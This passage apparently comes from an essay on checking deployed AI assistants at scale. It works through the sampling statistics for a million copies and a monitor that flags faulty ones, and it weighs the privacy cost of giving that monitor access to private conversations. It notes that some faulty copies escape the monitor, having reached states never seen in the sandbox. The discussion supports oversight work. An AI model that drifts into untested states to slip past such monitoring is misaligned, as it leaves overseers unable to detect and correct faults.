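A company with a million copies of a personal assistant can't fully evaluate each one every 23 days, and no choice of interval would solve this problem of scale. It can test a random sample instead. If 3,000 copies all pass, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the million are faulty. Almost 1,000 assistants could still be faulty, and the company couldn't tell from the sample which ones they are.

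A monitor could help find faulty copies. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are faulty, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. The company would have to test about 10,900 copies instead of a million, and it would find 900 of the faulty ones. The monitor would miss the other 100, perhaps because they had reached an end state that never appeared in the sandbox.

The monitor would also need access to each copy's state, which may include years of private conversations. The company could run the monitor on the user's own device and collect only the scores, but outsiders would then find it harder to verify the scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are voluntary and that market pressure won't lead every developer to adopt them. They leave how to require the measures by law to future work.
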